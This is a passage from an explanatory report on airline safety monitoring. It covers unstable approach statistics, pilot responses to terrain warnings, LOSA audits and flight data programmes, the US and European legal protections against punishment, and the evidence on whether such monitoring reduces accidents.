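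FlightGlobal (2020) reported that the database showed about 10 to 15 unstable approaches per 1,000 flights each month from January 2018 to March 2020. The rate then rose to about 28 in April and 37 in May, when the coronavirus pandemic had grounded much of the world's fleet. Confirming a rise from 12.5 to 28 per 1,000 takes only about 1,300 flights in each period, by the formula given earlier for comparing two periods.

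IATA warned airlines in an operations notice, which the international pilots' federation IFALPA reproduced on 15 July 2020 as *Unstable Approaches during Reduced Operations*. IATA identified high airspeed and low engine thrust as the main contributing factors and asked airlines to look for the same pattern in their own data. The warning reached pilots through IFALPA about six weeks after the end of May, much sooner than an accident investigation normally finishes. But it came too late for the crew of a Pakistan International Airlines A320 that crashed at Karachi on 22 May after an unstable approach.

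The notice included no explanation for the rise. Recordings would show high speed with low thrust if aircraft were arriving too high or too fast. With few other aircraft flying, controllers may have given crews shorter routes to the runway, leaving less time to slow down. Pilots were also flying less and may have been out of practice.

A third possibility is that crews were flying as before but the mix of flights had changed. Suppose that 90% of flights normally come from a group with 10 unstable approaches per 1,000, and 10% from a group with 40. The overall rate would be 13 per 1,000. If those proportions reversed, the overall rate would rise to 37, even though neither group's rate had changed. A shift that extreme is unlikely, but a smaller one could explain part of the rise. Analysts could test this by comparing rates for the same airlines, aircraft types and airports before and during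 the pandemic.

The normal rate in IATA's database, 1 to 1.5%, is also much lower than the 4% in the LOSA archive. The May 2020 peak of 3.7% would look unremarkable beside the LOSA figure, and it stands out only because IATA had more than two years of earlier data from the same programme.

The May 2020 figure appears to be the latest monthly rate made public, so it is unclear how quickly the rate fell as traffic recovered. IATA's *Examining Unstable Approaches Risk Mitigating Efforts* later reported that unstable approaches contributed to 26% of approach and landing accidents between 2016 and 2020, but this figure does not measure how often crews fly unstable approaches. In business aviation, stabilised approaches were still among the NBAA's main concerns from its accident analysis for the first quarter of 2026, as the title of *Stabilized Approaches Among Top Focus Areas* indicates.

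### Responses to terrain warnings

A terrain awareness and warning system (TAWS) alerts pilots when their aircraft is in danger of flying into the ground. In 2025, NBAA stated in its list of safety priorities that "only 27% of pilots responded correctly to a TAWS warning". It attributed the figure to flight data collected during 2024 and early 2025, but did not name the operators or say how many aircraft or warnings the data covered.

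The precision of the 27% figure depends on how many warnings it was based on. If there were 30, the true rate could plausibly lie between 11% and 43%. With 3,000 independent warnings, the range would be 25% to 29%. The NBAA refers to 27% of pilots, but flight data programmes count events, so the figure may mean 27% of warnings. If so, a few crews who repeatedly fly into an airport with frequent alerts could strongly influence it.

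The NBAA also did not define a correct response. The system gives cautions and more urgent warnings. After a caution, the crew should assess the situation and adjust the flight path until the caution stops, and after a warning, it should act immediately and go around if it is on approach (NBAA, 2026). An analyst has to decide how many seconds count as immediate and how steeply the aircraft must climb. If, for example, 27% of crews began to climb within five seconds and another 40% within ten, the same recordings would give a correct response rate of 27% with a five-second limit and 67% with a ten-second limit.

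Richard Meikle, head of safety at the private jet company NetJets, leads the NBAA's working group on these accidents. In March 2026 he told NBAA (2026) that response rates in the industry data his group had reviewed were "generally quite poor". He said it did not seem to matter whether crews were flying by day or night, in visual or instrument conditions, or over flat or mountainous ground. He may have been referring to the same data as the 27% figure, though he did not say so.

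If Meikle is right that responses are not much better at night or in cloud, it is less likely that pilots ignore warnings because they can see the ground and reasonably judge the warnings to be false. He suggested that crews may think they have more time than they do, or may not regard the warnings as genuine. Some warnings do seem to be a nuisance. For example, pilots have reported alerts on a long visual approach to Henderson Executive Airport near Las Vegas. Frequent false alarms at one airport could teach crews to ignore warnings elsewhere, including when they cannot see the terrain.

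The NBAA began surveying pilots in 2026 to learn their reasons, and was still asking for responses in its May/June magazine. The survey will have the same problem as the go-around study if pilots have to explain a decision after learning that it ended safely. An operator could get better evidence by having its gatekeeper contact the crew soon after each warning.

The 27% figure is a single measurement, so it could not show drift even if it were fully documented. Crews may have responded poorly ever since the equipment became common, or their responses may have worsened as nuisance alerts accumulated. Many of the operators that supplied the data probably still have recordings from earlier years. If they applied the same definition of a correct response to every year's recordings, they could find out which explanation is true.

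## How does protection from punishment keep the data honest?

Monitoring can detect drift only if crews fly monitored flights the way they fly all the others, and pilots who expect punishment have a reason not to. With an observer in the jump seat, they can follow the manual for one flight and return to their habits on the next. The FAA calls this "angel" performance, and Klinect and colleagues worried from the start that pilots would "fake good performance." A recorder runs on nearly every flight, so pilots can't hide their habits by behaving well for a day, but they can learn which values the airline tracks and keep those within limits, even if something else gets worse.

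Either distortion can look like a change in practice. Suppose that crews would deliberately depart from procedure on 60% of an airline's flights if nobody were watching. During the first audit, pilots are suspicious, and 40% of the crews who would have departed from procedure follow it because an observer is present. The audit finds deliberate departures on 36% of flights. Three years later, pilots have seen that nobody was punished, and only 20% of those crews still change their behavior for the observer. The second audit finds departures on 48% of flights. Departures appear to have risen by 12 percentage points, although crews fly the same way as before when nobody is watching.

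Trust probably grows between audits. Klinect and colleagues report that pilots resist audits less once the airline has told them the results and its plans, so a follow-up audit is more likely to capture normal flying. A rise in departures from procedure between a first and second audit is therefore weak evidence of drift. If trust has grown, a fall is stronger evidence of improvement than it would be otherwise.

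Pilots who are punished for what recorded data shows may trade one risk for another. Suppose an airline fines pilots for hard landings. A pilot can soften the touchdown by holding the aircraft just above the runway for longer, but at a typical landing speed each extra second uses about 70 metres of runway. In the earlier touchdown example, a shift of that size made landings beyond the limit about eight times as common. The airline would record fewer hard landings while more of its aircraft landed long.

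An analyst who keeps the full distribution of each measurement has some chance of noticing when pilots are adjusting their flying to stay within a limit. If the limit is on something they control closely, such as approach speed, unusually few values will fall just beyond it and unusually many just inside it. A general improvement in flying would shift the rest of the distribution too. This check works only for things the recorder measures.

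### The purpose of each LOSA safeguard

Pilots can have several different fears about an observer, and LOSA has a separate safeguard for each:

| What the pilot may fear | Safeguard | Why it helps |
|---|---|---|
| A manager will find out who made a mistake | Observers write down no names, flight numbers or dates | The form does not directly identify the crew |
| The observation is really a test | The crew can refuse without giving a reason | Pilots cannot turn away an examiner on a line check so easily |
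| Managers will break their promise | Management and the pilots' association sponsor the audit jointly | The association can object publicly or withdraw its support |
| Someone at the airline will search the files | A trusted third party can store the data | Managers do not hold the original forms |

Leaving out names is not enough to keep the pilots anonymous. The observation form in the ICAO manual records the cities, the aircraft type and each pilot's years of experience. In the completed example described earlier, colleagues could probably recognise the two pilots from those details, since the first officer had flown the type for only a month. Klinect and colleagues also want only the observer and the data analysts to know who made a particular observation, presumably because anyone with the observer's schedule could find the flight.

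This is why it matters who stores the forms. When ICAO published its manual in 2002, all observations went directly to the University of Texas. Klinect and colleagues say that an airline running its own audit should send the observations to one person appointed jointly by management and the union. The data still have to come back to the airline for the roundtable that checks them against its manuals. Attendees may recognise a flight, so the signed promise not to discipline anyone has to cover what they learn there.

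The right to refuse observation protects the data as well as the pilots, because a crew that would behave differently in front of an observer can decline. In *What makes LOSA different from other observational methods*, the LOSA Collaborative claims that this right alone "drastically changes the observation environment from suspicion to trust", but offers only its experience as evidence.

Refusals can also bias the data if the crews who refuse fly differently from the others. Suppose observers see a deliberate departure from procedure on 49% of the flights they ride on. If 2% of the crews they approached refused, the true share for all the approached flights would be between 48% and 50%, whether none, some or all of the refusing crews departed from procedure. If 20% refused, it could be anywhere from 39% to 59%, which is too wide to be much use for measuring drift.

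A high refusal rate also suggests that some of the crews who agreed are wary and may be performing for the observer. Klinect and colleagues say such a rate should lead to "an immediate suspension of the project", though they report that refusals are normally few. ICAO and the FAA likewise treat many refusals as a sign of mistrust that the airline has to address. None of the three gives a refusal rate at which to stop the audit. An airline could set one before the audit starts, when it has no results to protect. To test whether pilots are ready, Klinect and colleagues suggest stopping some of them at random in the crew room and asking what LOSA is for.

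The developers say that airlines have kept their promise not to punish pilots for what observers see. Klinect and colleagues wrote in 2003 that, to the LOSA Collaborative's knowledge, no pilot had been disciplined over anything seen on more than 2,200 LOSA flights. ICAO's manual reports the same result for more than 6,000 University of Texas observations, though it puts the LOSA archive at just over 2,000 flights. The larger figure may include the university's earlier audits of crew resource management. Both claims come from the organisations that developed and promoted the method, and a pilot whose airline punished him quietly might never have told them.

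### What US law protects

Flight data need different protection because an airline can find out from its own schedule who flew each aircraft. The FAA's proposed rule, *Flight Operational Quality Assurance Program* (2000), described four concerns among airlines and pilots. The FAA might penalise them for violations found in the data, the public might obtain the data under freedom of information law, airlines might discipline pilots, and the data might expose airlines to more lawsuits. The FAA said it had no power to resolve the last two.

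The FAA had promised in a policy letter not to use the data punitively, but airlines and pilots' associations said they would stop taking part unless the promise was put into law. The FAA's first proposal would have ruled out punitive enforcement but allowed "remedial" enforcement, such as action against an operator that was not qualified to fly. Industry groups replied that this exception "utterly destroys the spirit, intent, and operational effectiveness" of a monitoring programme, and the FAA removed the exception.

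The final rule, published in the FAA's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance Program* (2001), became section 13.401 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations. It protects only airlines and other operators whose programme the FAA has approved. To get approval, an operator must submit a plan, keep it up to date and follow it. The plan has to cover four things:

- how the operator will collect and analyse data from routine flights, and which data it will collect
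- how it will correct problems that the data reveal
- how it will give the FAA aggregate data
- how it will tell the FAA about each correction

Aggregate data are summary statistics from many flights, such as the average of each flight's highest descent rate below 2,000 feet, by fleet and airport. The operator does not have to hand over data from individual flights. In return for the aggregate data, the FAA will not use either kind of data in an enforcement action against the operator or its employees, "except for criminal or deliberate acts".

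That exception could be very wide, because the rule defines the programme and the two kinds of data but not "deliberate." Many of the deliberate departures that LOSA observers record break only company procedure, which does not necessarily violate federal regulations. But a crew that knowingly breaks a regulation to save time would seem to fall within the exception, even if many other crews do the same. Recorders don't capture intent, so the FAA would usually need other evidence to use the exception. The protection therefore depends partly on this limit in the data and partly on the FAA's restraint.

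The rule also lets the FAA act on the data in other ways. If aggregate data show a high rate of unstable approaches at one airport, the FAA can send inspectors there and take enforcement action over what they see. The rule would not protect a pilot whose unstable approach was seen by an inspector in the cockpit, even though it would protect the same pilot if the approach had only been recorded. When the FAA adopted the rule, it said it expected to use the data to direct its inspections.

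The FAA can withdraw its approval if an operator fails to make a correction that the data show is necessary, fails to stop a continuing pattern of violations after a warning, or wilfully breaks the regulations. The operator may keep monitoring, but section 13.401 will not protect the data it collects after the withdrawal. This gives the FAA some leverage over an airline that collects evidence of drift and does nothing about it.

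Section 13.401 would not protect a LOSA observer's notes, because it covers only digital flight data. Pilots observed in an audit have to rely on the agreement with the airline and the omission of their names.

### Keeping the data from the public

Part 193 of the same title limits public disclosure. It carries out a 1996 law that bars the FAA from releasing safety information people provide voluntarily if two conditions hold. The first is that such information helps the FAA do its job and releasing it would likely discourage people from providing it. The second is that withholding it is consistent with the FAA's safety responsibilities. The FAA must then issue an order naming the information it will protect.

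The FAA issued the order for flight data in April 2003. The version now in force, *Designation of Flight Operational Quality Assurance Information as Protected from Public Disclosure* (2022), made only administrative changes. The FAA withholds flight data, pilots' identities, an operator's aggregate data and reports, and the corrections it has made. It also withholds the operator's name. Other government agencies can receive the information only after agreeing in writing to follow the same rules.

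Confidentiality also has exceptions. The FAA may publish summaries without names to explain a change in its rules or to warn others about a problem across the aviation system. It may name the operators that have approved programmes. It may also release information to support enforcement over criminal or deliberate acts, so section 13.401's failure to define "deliberate" affects confidentiality as well as punishment.

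In 2012, Congress passed a separate law exempting safety data voluntarily submitted to the FAA from freedom of information requests. The law explicitly covers both LOSA and flight data monitoring, so an airline that shares an audit with the FAA has some protection against the audit's release.

### European and international rules

Section 13.401 restricts only the FAA. European law also places a duty on the airline. The EU's air operations rules, Regulation 965/2012, require its flight data monitoring programme to be non-punitive and to have adequate safeguards for the sources of the data. An airline that routinely fined pilots for exceedances would have trouble complying. In the United States, only the airline's agreement with its pilots might prevent such fines.

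A second European law, Regulation 376/2014, protects people who report safety events and those whom the reports mention. Employers may not penalise them on the basis of the report unless the person committed wilful misconduct, or showed both a manifest and serious disregard of an obvious risk and a profound failure to take the care that the situation clearly required. A pilot who deliberately runs a checklist from memory would probably not fall under the second exception unless the risk was obvious and serious. The European wording therefore protects an ordinary shortcut more clearly than the American phrase "deliberate acts" does. However, the regulation does not override national criminal law, so a prosecutor may still be able to act.

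ICAO requires its member states to protect the sources of data in flight data monitoring programmes, following principles in Annex 19 to its founding convention. States can make exceptions if the facts reasonably suggest gross negligence, wilful misconduct or a crime. They can also release information needed for the administration of justice or for safety, if the benefit outweighs the likely harm to the future supply of information. ICAO sets standards for states, so a pilot's protection depends on how each country has written them into its law.

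### What a gatekeeper may and may not do

In the United States, the gatekeeper is normally a member of the pilots' association. The main basis for the role is the agreement between the airline and its pilots, because the FAA left airline discipline for the two sides to settle.

When calling a crew about a serious exceedance, the gatekeeper can ask what the pilots saw, what the controller told them and why they continued. The gatekeeper then gives the analyst the explanation without the names. If the agreement allows it, the gatekeeper can also discuss the flight with the pilots as a lesson or arrange extra training.

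The gatekeeper may not give a pilot's name to a chief pilot who is curious or angry about an event, or pass names to the FAA with the aggregate data. The gatekeeper also should not search the data for one pilot's flights for a manager who wants evidence in an unrelated dispute. Such a search would use the programme to build a case against someone, and other pilots would soon hear about it.

European guidance asks airlines to put these arrangements in a document that management and pilots' representatives sign. It should state who can see the data, how long the airline keeps them, how crews will be contacted, and when a pilot should receive advice or training. It should also set out when the airline may lift confidentiality because of gross negligence or a significant continuing safety concern. Agreeing on those conditions before anyone knows which pilot they will affect makes it harder for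 management to stretch them or for the union to resist them.

### Evidence that people behave differently when watched

The best measurement of how people change their behavior when watched comes from hospitals. In *Quantification of the Hawthorne effect in hand hygiene compliance monitoring*, Srigley, Furness and colleagues (2014) used an electronic system that recorded every use of soap and hand-rub dispensers in two hospital units for eight months. The system also tracked the auditors who came to check whether staff cleaned their hands. Staff used each dispenser within sight of an auditor an average of 3.75 times an hour, compared with 1.48 times for dispensers out of sight at the same time. A week earlier, they had used the dispensers now within sight 1.07 times an hour.

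The auditors would therefore have reported much better hygiene than was normal. Busy periods during their visits are unlikely to explain the whole difference, given the comparison with other dispensers at the same time. The study shows that the distortion can be large and that independent electronic data can measure it. It does not test the effect of protection from punishment, because it did not compare auditors who could get staff into trouble with auditors who could not.

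There is less evidence on protection itself. ICAO's manual reports that audits at more than ten airlines in the early 1990s found crews' actual teamwork "quite different" from what training departments had depicted. This finding compares protected observation with settings in which instructors judged the crew, but the manual gives no figures for the difference, and flights differ from simulator sessions in other ways. For example, ICAO points out that a simulator crew has no passengers to deliver on time. Joseph and Moulin found that most of the available documents on LOSA came from its developers and that few were critical, so independent confirmation is hard to find.

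Not all crews behave perfectly during LOSA observations. The Boeing 777 captain disregarded a speed instruction from air traffic control while an observer sat behind him. One case is only an anecdote, but crews deliberately deviated on 49% of flights, so it cannot be true that nearly all of them perform faultlessly for the observer.

The 49% figure doesn't measure how many crews change their behaviour for the observer. If a third of the crews who would otherwise have departed from procedure followed it because they were being watched, the true share would be about 73%. Some of the recorded departures may be so routine that pilots no longer think to hide them. LOSA would then capture accepted shortcuts well but miss the behaviour that pilots know their colleagues would condemn.

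Recorded data also reveal events that pilots fail to report. US pilots had been required for many years to report exceeding the maximum speed for a flap setting, but the FAA wrote in 2000 that monitoring showed this happening more often than anyone had realised. Fear of punishment may have kept some pilots quiet, but the FAA's explanation was that crews can miss a brief exceedance during a busy approach. Those events would go unreported even if pilots were fully protected from punishment.

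A well-known accident illustrates how pilots might fly to avoid a measured limit, but it provides little evidence that they do. In May 2010, an Air India Express Boeing 737 touched down about 5,200 feet along the runway at Mangalore in India and ran off the end, killing 158 people. The court of inquiry discussed the airline's limits for hard landings, and a pilot who feared breaking such a limit might well float along the runway. But the inquiry found that the direct cause was the captain's failure to abandon an unstable approach, despite three calls from the first officer to go around. An aircraft that arrives too high and too fast tends to land long whatever its pilot thinks about hard landings. To show that punishment changes how pilots fly, researchers would have to compare many pilots' landings, including touchdown distances, before and after an airline introduced or removed penalties.

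We have better evidence that protection affects whether airlines collect and share data at all. The 2001 rule required operators with approved programmes to give the FAA aggregate data, but the FAA says those airlines had not let such data leave their premises before the order on public disclosure. Operators now submit summary data to the ASIAS programme. Twelve US operators had monitoring programmes when the FAA published the rule in 2001, and the FAA identified 30 as candidates for approval. By 2026, 57 had voluntary programmes.

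We would expect this growth if protection mattered, but it had begun earlier. The number of programmes rose from four at the end of 1997 to twelve in 2001. Recording and storing data also became much cheaper over the period. The number of programmes does not show how the pilots in them fly.

An airline could copy the hospital study to test whether pilots fly differently when observed. The third party that holds the LOSA data would need a temporary list of the flights that carried an observer. It would compare recordings of those flights with recordings of other flights on the same routes, give the airline only the averages, and destroy the list. With the figures from the earlier touchdown example, confirming a difference of 20 metres in the average touchdown point would take about 390 observed flights and as many unobserved ones. Pilots would have to agree in advance, since the comparison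 briefly reconnects the two kinds of data that LOSA keeps apart. The comparison would miss changes that don't show up in the recordings, such as better briefings.

### Does protection shelter bad pilots?

An airline's promise not to punish pilots can also protect those who repeatedly take risks. This is largely true of LOSA. Observers usually see a crew once and don't record names, so the audit cannot identify repeat offenders. An airline has to find them through line checks, reports from colleagues or recorded data.

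Flight data monitoring can find pilots who repeatedly skip checks, provided the gatekeeper can link a pilot's flights over time. A gatekeeper who saw the Bedford Gulfstream crew's record of skipped flight-control checks could have spoken to both pilots long before the accident. Under the European guidance, the airline could take further action if the pilots kept skipping the checks, because that would be a continuing safety concern.

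Punishing pilots according to their number of exceedances would penalise many who are no worse than their colleagues. Suppose an airline has 1,000 pilots who each make 300 landings a year. For 980 of them, 0.74% of landings are hard, the rate found in the Airbus data described earlier. The other 20 have three times that rate. If the airline penalised everyone with five or more hard landings in a year, it would catch about 16 of the 20, but also about 73 of the 980. Roughly four out of five of those penalised would be ordinary pilots who had been unlucky.

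A count like this is a good reason to talk to a pilot, but not to fine one. Three years of data would help, but with a threshold of 13 hard landings over that time, the airline would pick out about 19 pilots from each group, so half of them would still be ordinary pilots. A threat of punishment would also give all 1,000 pilots a reason to float along the runway to avoid a hard landing.

Anonymity also makes it harder to find out why crews depart from procedure. LOSA observers can ask questions during the cruise, but if an analyst notices a pattern months later, nobody can go back and ask the crews about it.

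The gatekeeper solves this problem for flight data inside one airline, but not for LOSA or for data pooled across airlines. But attaching names to the observations would help only if pilots kept speaking freely, and a pilot who faces punishment for a deliberate shortcut has good reason to say he forgot.

### Courts and the public

None of the US rules described here prevents a court from demanding data from an airline. The 1996 law restrains the FAA and other agencies that receive information from the FAA, which said it had no power over civil liability. Courts have disagreed about similar material. In litigation over the 1995 crash of an American Airlines flight near Cali, Colombia, a federal court in Florida gave pilots' voluntary safety reports a qualified privilege, which protects them unless the other side shows a strong enough need. In 2008, a federal court in Kentucky refused to recognise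 such a privilege in litigation over a Comair crash at Lexington. Both cases concerned written reports, so they do not settle how courts would treat flight data.

The surest defence is to hold less information that could identify anyone. LOSA observers don't write down names, so a court cannot obtain names from their records. An airline can also remove the link between flight data and crews after a set time, although US operators have to keep recorder data for at least 60 days after a serious accident or incident. Keeping the link for longer, such as three years, gives the gatekeeper more chance to notice that the same pilot keeps having the same problem, but it also leaves more identifiable data for a court to demand.

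Confidentiality also disadvantages passengers, who cannot find out from the FAA which airline has a rising rate of unstable approaches or what that airline has done about it. The FAA argues that it can check both the correction and the later trend itself, and that it would not receive the data without confidentiality. That defence is reasonable as long as the FAA does check and is willing to withdraw its approval from an airline that fails to act. People outside the agency have little way to tell whether it does, because the order that protects the data also covers the corrections that airlines report.

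## Does monitoring routine flights make flying safer?

Monitoring makes flying safer only if it finds departures from procedure, the airline acts on them, and accidents become less common as a result. Audits and recorders clearly find departures. Practice reportedly improved at several airlines after they acted on the findings, but most of these reports come from the airlines themselves. The evidence that accidents then became less common is much weaker.

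### From a finding to a repeat measurement

The ICAO manual on LOSA tells airlines to follow a "safety change process" with eight steps:

1. Measure normal operations to find targets for improvement.
2. Analyse each target in detail.
3. List changes that might help.
4. Assess the risks and rank the changes.
5. Choose changes and fund them.
6. Make the changes.
7. Allow time for them to settle.
8. Measure again.

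The last step matters partly because a correction can create new problems. After Continental Airlines shortened the normal checklists for its Boeing 737s, its pilots were less satisfied with checklists in 2000 than in 1996.

Continental spread the process over four years, according to *"Threat & Error Management" for Flight Test*, a presentation by its safety director, Gunther (2006). In the first year, the airline held the audit, analysed the data and developed a training course. Over the next two years it trained its pilots and examiners and revised its procedures, and in the fourth year it prepared for the next audit.

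### Continental's repeat audit

Continental's 1996 audit revealed problems with checklists and a lack of clear guidelines on when to break off an approach. Merritt and Klinect suggest that the lack of guidelines could explain the airline's rate of unstable approaches. The airline set up committees from flight operations, ground operations, training and safety to work on solutions, and gave every pilot a one-day course on threats and errors that covered the audit's findings.

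Observers returned between June and September 2000 and watched 358 crews on 385 flights, according to Gunther (2003), in *LOSA Data and Emergency and Abnormal Situations*. Merritt and Klinect quote Gunther as reporting a 70% reduction in "non-conforming approaches", those that did not meet the airline's criteria for a stable approach. But his own slides from the same year give 60% for unstable approaches and 70% for checklist errors. Two other accounts, which do not name the airline, report similar results:

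| Source | Airline and audits | Fall in unstable approaches | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merritt and Klinect | Continental, 1996 and 2000 | 70% | "Sizeable improvement" in checklist use |
| Gunther, 2006 | Continental, 1996 and 2000 | 60% | Checklist errors fell by 70% |
| ICAO | Unnamed, 1996 and 1998 | 62%, from 34.2% to 13.1% of approaches | Checklist errors fell from 25% to 15%; crews caught 55% of their errors, up from 15% |
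| Flight Safety Foundation | Unnamed US airline, three years apart | 70%, counting only those continued below 1,000 feet | Crews caught twice the share of errors; captains' leadership ratings improved |

These three successes may include the same airline more than once. The airline ICAO describes could well be Continental, because it pioneered LOSA, starting in 1996, and set up committees on checklists and unstable approaches. The airline the Flight Safety Foundation describes could also be Continental, although the dates do not match exactly. Only three airlines had repeated a LOSA by October 2004. If all four accounts describe Continental, the 60% and 70% figures might come from different definitions of an unstable approach.

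The drop that ICAO reports is probably too large to be chance. Confirming a drop from 34.2% to 13.1% takes about 60 flights in each audit, by the formula given earlier for comparing two periods, and ICAO's data come from 100 flights in all. The drop in checklist errors is less certain. If the figures are shares of flights, confirming a drop from 25% to 15% would take about 250 flights in each audit.

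ICAO and Gunther say that the airline's flight data monitoring also showed a decline in unstable approaches, which makes it unlikely that the observers had simply become more lenient. ICAO adds that the later audit used stricter criteria than the first. Any growth in pilots' trust between the audits would also tend to hide an improvement.

The mix of observers could also have affected the results. Gunther said in a 2003 presentation that Continental's own observers logged more errors than the university's, although he later said that pilots and non-pilots recorded much the same things. If the airline's staff made a larger share of the observations in 2000 than in 1996, the true improvement was greater than the audits showed.

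All the figures come from the airline or the people who worked with it on LOSA. There was no comparison group, so it is impossible to know how much Continental would have improved anyway. An airline that targets its worst results will also usually see some improvement at the next audit, because those results were partly bad luck.

Continental had other reasons to work on its checklists. On 19 February 1996, one of its DC-9s landed at Houston with its wheels up and slid 2,089 metres, causing 12 minor injuries. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Flight Crew's Failure to Perform Landing Checklist Results in DC-9 Wheels-up Landing* (1997) attributes the accident to the missed checklist. The NTSB's *Wheels-Up Landing, Continental Airlines Flight 1943* (1997) raised concerns about checklist design, crew training and adherence to SOPs. The NTSB had already found that another Continental crew failed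 to follow a checklist and left the heating for the airspeed sensors off. Ice or snow then blocked the sensors, and the aircraft ran off the runway after the crew abandoned the take-off. The airline might have improved its checklists in response to these accidents even without an audit, but the accidents do not so easily explain the improvement in approaches.

The checklist results also bear on whether deliberate departures from procedure cause other errors. Gunther's 2003 presentation reports a significant drop in "protocol" checklist errors but no change in unintentional ones. He does not define protocol errors, but the contrast suggests they were deliberate departures, such as running a checklist from memory. If so, crews followed the manual's checklist procedures more closely but made as many unintentional mistakes with checklists as before. We would expect this if deliberate departures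 are mainly a sign of weaker crews or a poor procedure, though one airline's results can't settle the question.

As a side effect, the training may also have made pilots feel less vulnerable. In Continental's surveys, pilots' belief in their own invulnerability fell from 1996 to 1999, then rose substantially in 2000. Gunther could not tell whether the training had given them justified confidence or made them overconfident.

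### IranAir, United and the airlines with few unstable approaches

IranAir held its first audit in 2009. *Drawing the Line* (Darby, 2012) reports the results from a conference paper co-written by a safety specialist at the airline. Observers recorded at least one crew error on 94% of flights and as many as 20 on one flight. The airline then changed the standard operating procedures for some of its fleets, its policy on stabilised approaches and its rules against distracting conversation in the cockpit. It also sent memos to the pilots of each fleet and revised their training. A second audit, held after these changes, showed improvement in every category of error.

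The audits covered six aircraft types, with a minimum of only ten observations for each. ICAO advises airlines to treat results from fewer than 25 crews as case studies, so any conclusions from the smaller samples are very uncertain. Improvement in every category could mean the training had broad effects, but more lenient observers or an easier season would also lower all the counts. Unlike Continental, IranAir does not appear to have checked the result against recorded data.

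United Airlines used recorded data to track whether its corrections worked. Ed Soliday, its head of safety, gave two examples in Aviation Today's *Air Safety and the Coefficient of Fiction* (2000). Crews had been extending the flaps or slats above the permitted speed 3.4 times per 100 flights, and the airline reduced this to 0.3. On its new Airbus A320s, both pilots sometimes moved their controls at once. The computer combines the two inputs, so the aircraft may not respond as either pilot expects. These simultaneous inputs fell from 1.44 to 0.4 per 100 flights in three months.

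Recorder data can't be skewed by observers becoming more lenient, and by the same formula, only about 290 flights in each period are needed to confirm a fall from 3.4% to 0.3%. United's figures are therefore good evidence that practice changed, but weaker evidence that monitoring caused the change, especially on the A320, where pilots may have stopped making dual inputs as they got used to a new aircraft.

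Airlines can also use pooled data to correct problems outside their control. Gunther reports that US airlines found several airports where air traffic control or local conditions tended to leave aircraft too high or too fast. Airlines and controllers at Orlando then designed a new approach procedure together, and they were developing others for Honolulu, Albuquerque and Newark. He gives no figures for unstable approaches before and after the new procedure.

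In a 2013 talk reported by Werfelman, Klinect said that some airlines in the LOSA archive had unstable approach rates below 1%, compared with 4% across the whole archive. These airlines typically required crews to be stable by 1,500 feet and asked pilots why they had flown unstable approaches. The higher target gives crews time to recover. At a descent rate of 700 feet a minute, a crew still too fast at 1,500 feet has nearly a minute and a half to slow down before reaching 500 feet, the limit that LOSA observers use in good visibility.

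The low rates are probably not just luck. In an audit of 180 flights, a rate below 1% means no more than one unstable approach. An airline whose true rate was 4% would do that well in only about one audit in 180, and the archive covered just over 70 airlines. It is less certain that the two practices caused the low rates. Klinect did not say how many airlines with higher rates had the same practices, and an airline careful enough to adopt them may do many other things well.

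### The evidence on accidents

No published study appears to isolate the effect of LOSA or flight data monitoring on accidents. The closest evidence is a comparison by Chris Hart, who led the FAA's work on system safety. According to Aviation Today, he grouped airlines by how long they had monitored flight data and compared their accident rates from 1976 to 1996. In the last seven years of that period, airlines with more than 14 years of monitoring had one-sixth the world average accident rate and half the rate of US airlines.

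Those two ratios imply that the rate for US airlines was a third of the world average, although Aviation Today says none of them had a monitoring programme at the time. Most of the sixfold difference could therefore arise without monitoring. The twofold difference from US airlines is a better starting point for estimating the effect of monitoring, but it still compares different airlines.

Hart warned against inferring cause and effect. Airlines with monitoring might have newer aircraft, spend more time in airspace with radar or fly fewer approaches without precise vertical guidance. Airlines with a stronger safety culture might also have been the first to invest in monitoring, which could explain why those with the longest programmes had the lowest accident rates.

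Accident rates can differ substantially between generations of aircraft. Airbus' *Hull Losses* shows that in 2025, the newest generation of jets had 0.10 hull losses (accidents that destroy an aircraft or damage it beyond economic repair) per million flights, less than a third of the previous generation's rate. The aircraft in Hart's comparison were older, but different airlines fly different generations, and a gap that size would be more than enough to account for a twofold difference.

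IATA has made a similar comparison for IOSA, its own safety audit, which is separate from LOSA. FlightGlobal (2011) reported a clear difference in safety between airlines that carried out safety audits and those that did not. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of auditing either, because airlines that can pass an audit may already be safer.

A controlled study would be difficult because accidents are rare. If monitoring halved the 2025 world accident rate, confirming the effect would take about 36 million flights with monitoring and as many without, which together equal nearly two years of the world's traffic. ICAO has also required monitoring on larger aircraft since 2005, so few similar airlines without it remain to compare.

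A more modest benefit would be almost impossible to detect. The figures given earlier from IATA and from Blajev and Curtis together suggest that unstable approaches contribute to about 17% of all accidents (26% of 65%). If every airline cut unstable approaches by 70%, as Continental reported, and the related accidents fell in proportion, total accidents would fall by about 12%. Confirming that would take roughly 800 million flights before the change and another 800 million after it, each equal to about 20 years of the world's traffic. The lack of proof is therefore only weak evidence that monitoring doesn't work. Reducing unstable approaches probably prevents some accidents, but nobody has measured how many.

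### Why findings go unused

The benefit also depends on what airlines do with the results. Klinect said many airlines give their LOSA data to flight operations, standards or training staff who already have too much work and are "always fighting the latest crisis". He said "there's no crisis or urgency associated with predictive data", so managers can put off responding to a rising error rate in a way they can't after an accident.

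He proposed an independent review board, mainly of line pilots, to study the data and take solutions to management. The board would have time for the work, and its members would know why crews skip a step. But it could not fund a change or order another department to make one. It could end up like the managers in the go-around survey who were most worried about compliance but could only recommend changes. Klinect also said that any action needs management's support.

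Before the LOSA Collaborative audits an airline, the airline and its pilots sign an agreement that obliges both to use the results to improve safety. But LOSA, unlike flight data monitoring, does not need FAA approval. If a US airline ignores the audit report, the FAA therefore has no approval to withdraw, and the airline faces pressure only from its own pilots.

Recordings can also go unused because nobody looks for the right thing. The Gulfstream that crashed at Bedford had recorded its crew skipping flight-control checks for months or years. It is unclear whether anyone examined those recordings before the crash, but the NTSB says a review of the data during its investigation revealed the pattern. A safety officer at Gulfstream told NBAA (2020) that the discovery "changed the complexion of this investigation entirely", because it showed a habit instead of a single lapse.

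Even a regular review might have missed the habit. A skipped check does not push any recorded value past a limit, so it would not show up as an exceedance unless an analyst had written a test for it. The rest of business aviation had the same gap in monitoring. Some of the recordings in the NBAA study were made up to 17 months before the crash, so there was already evidence that other crews skipped the check.

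More recording can even widen the gap between what an airline records and what its managers know. Aviation Today applies to airlines a ratio from John Gall's 1975 book *Systemantics*, the "coefficient of fiction":

coefficient of fiction = reality that fails to reach officials ÷ total reality presented to the system

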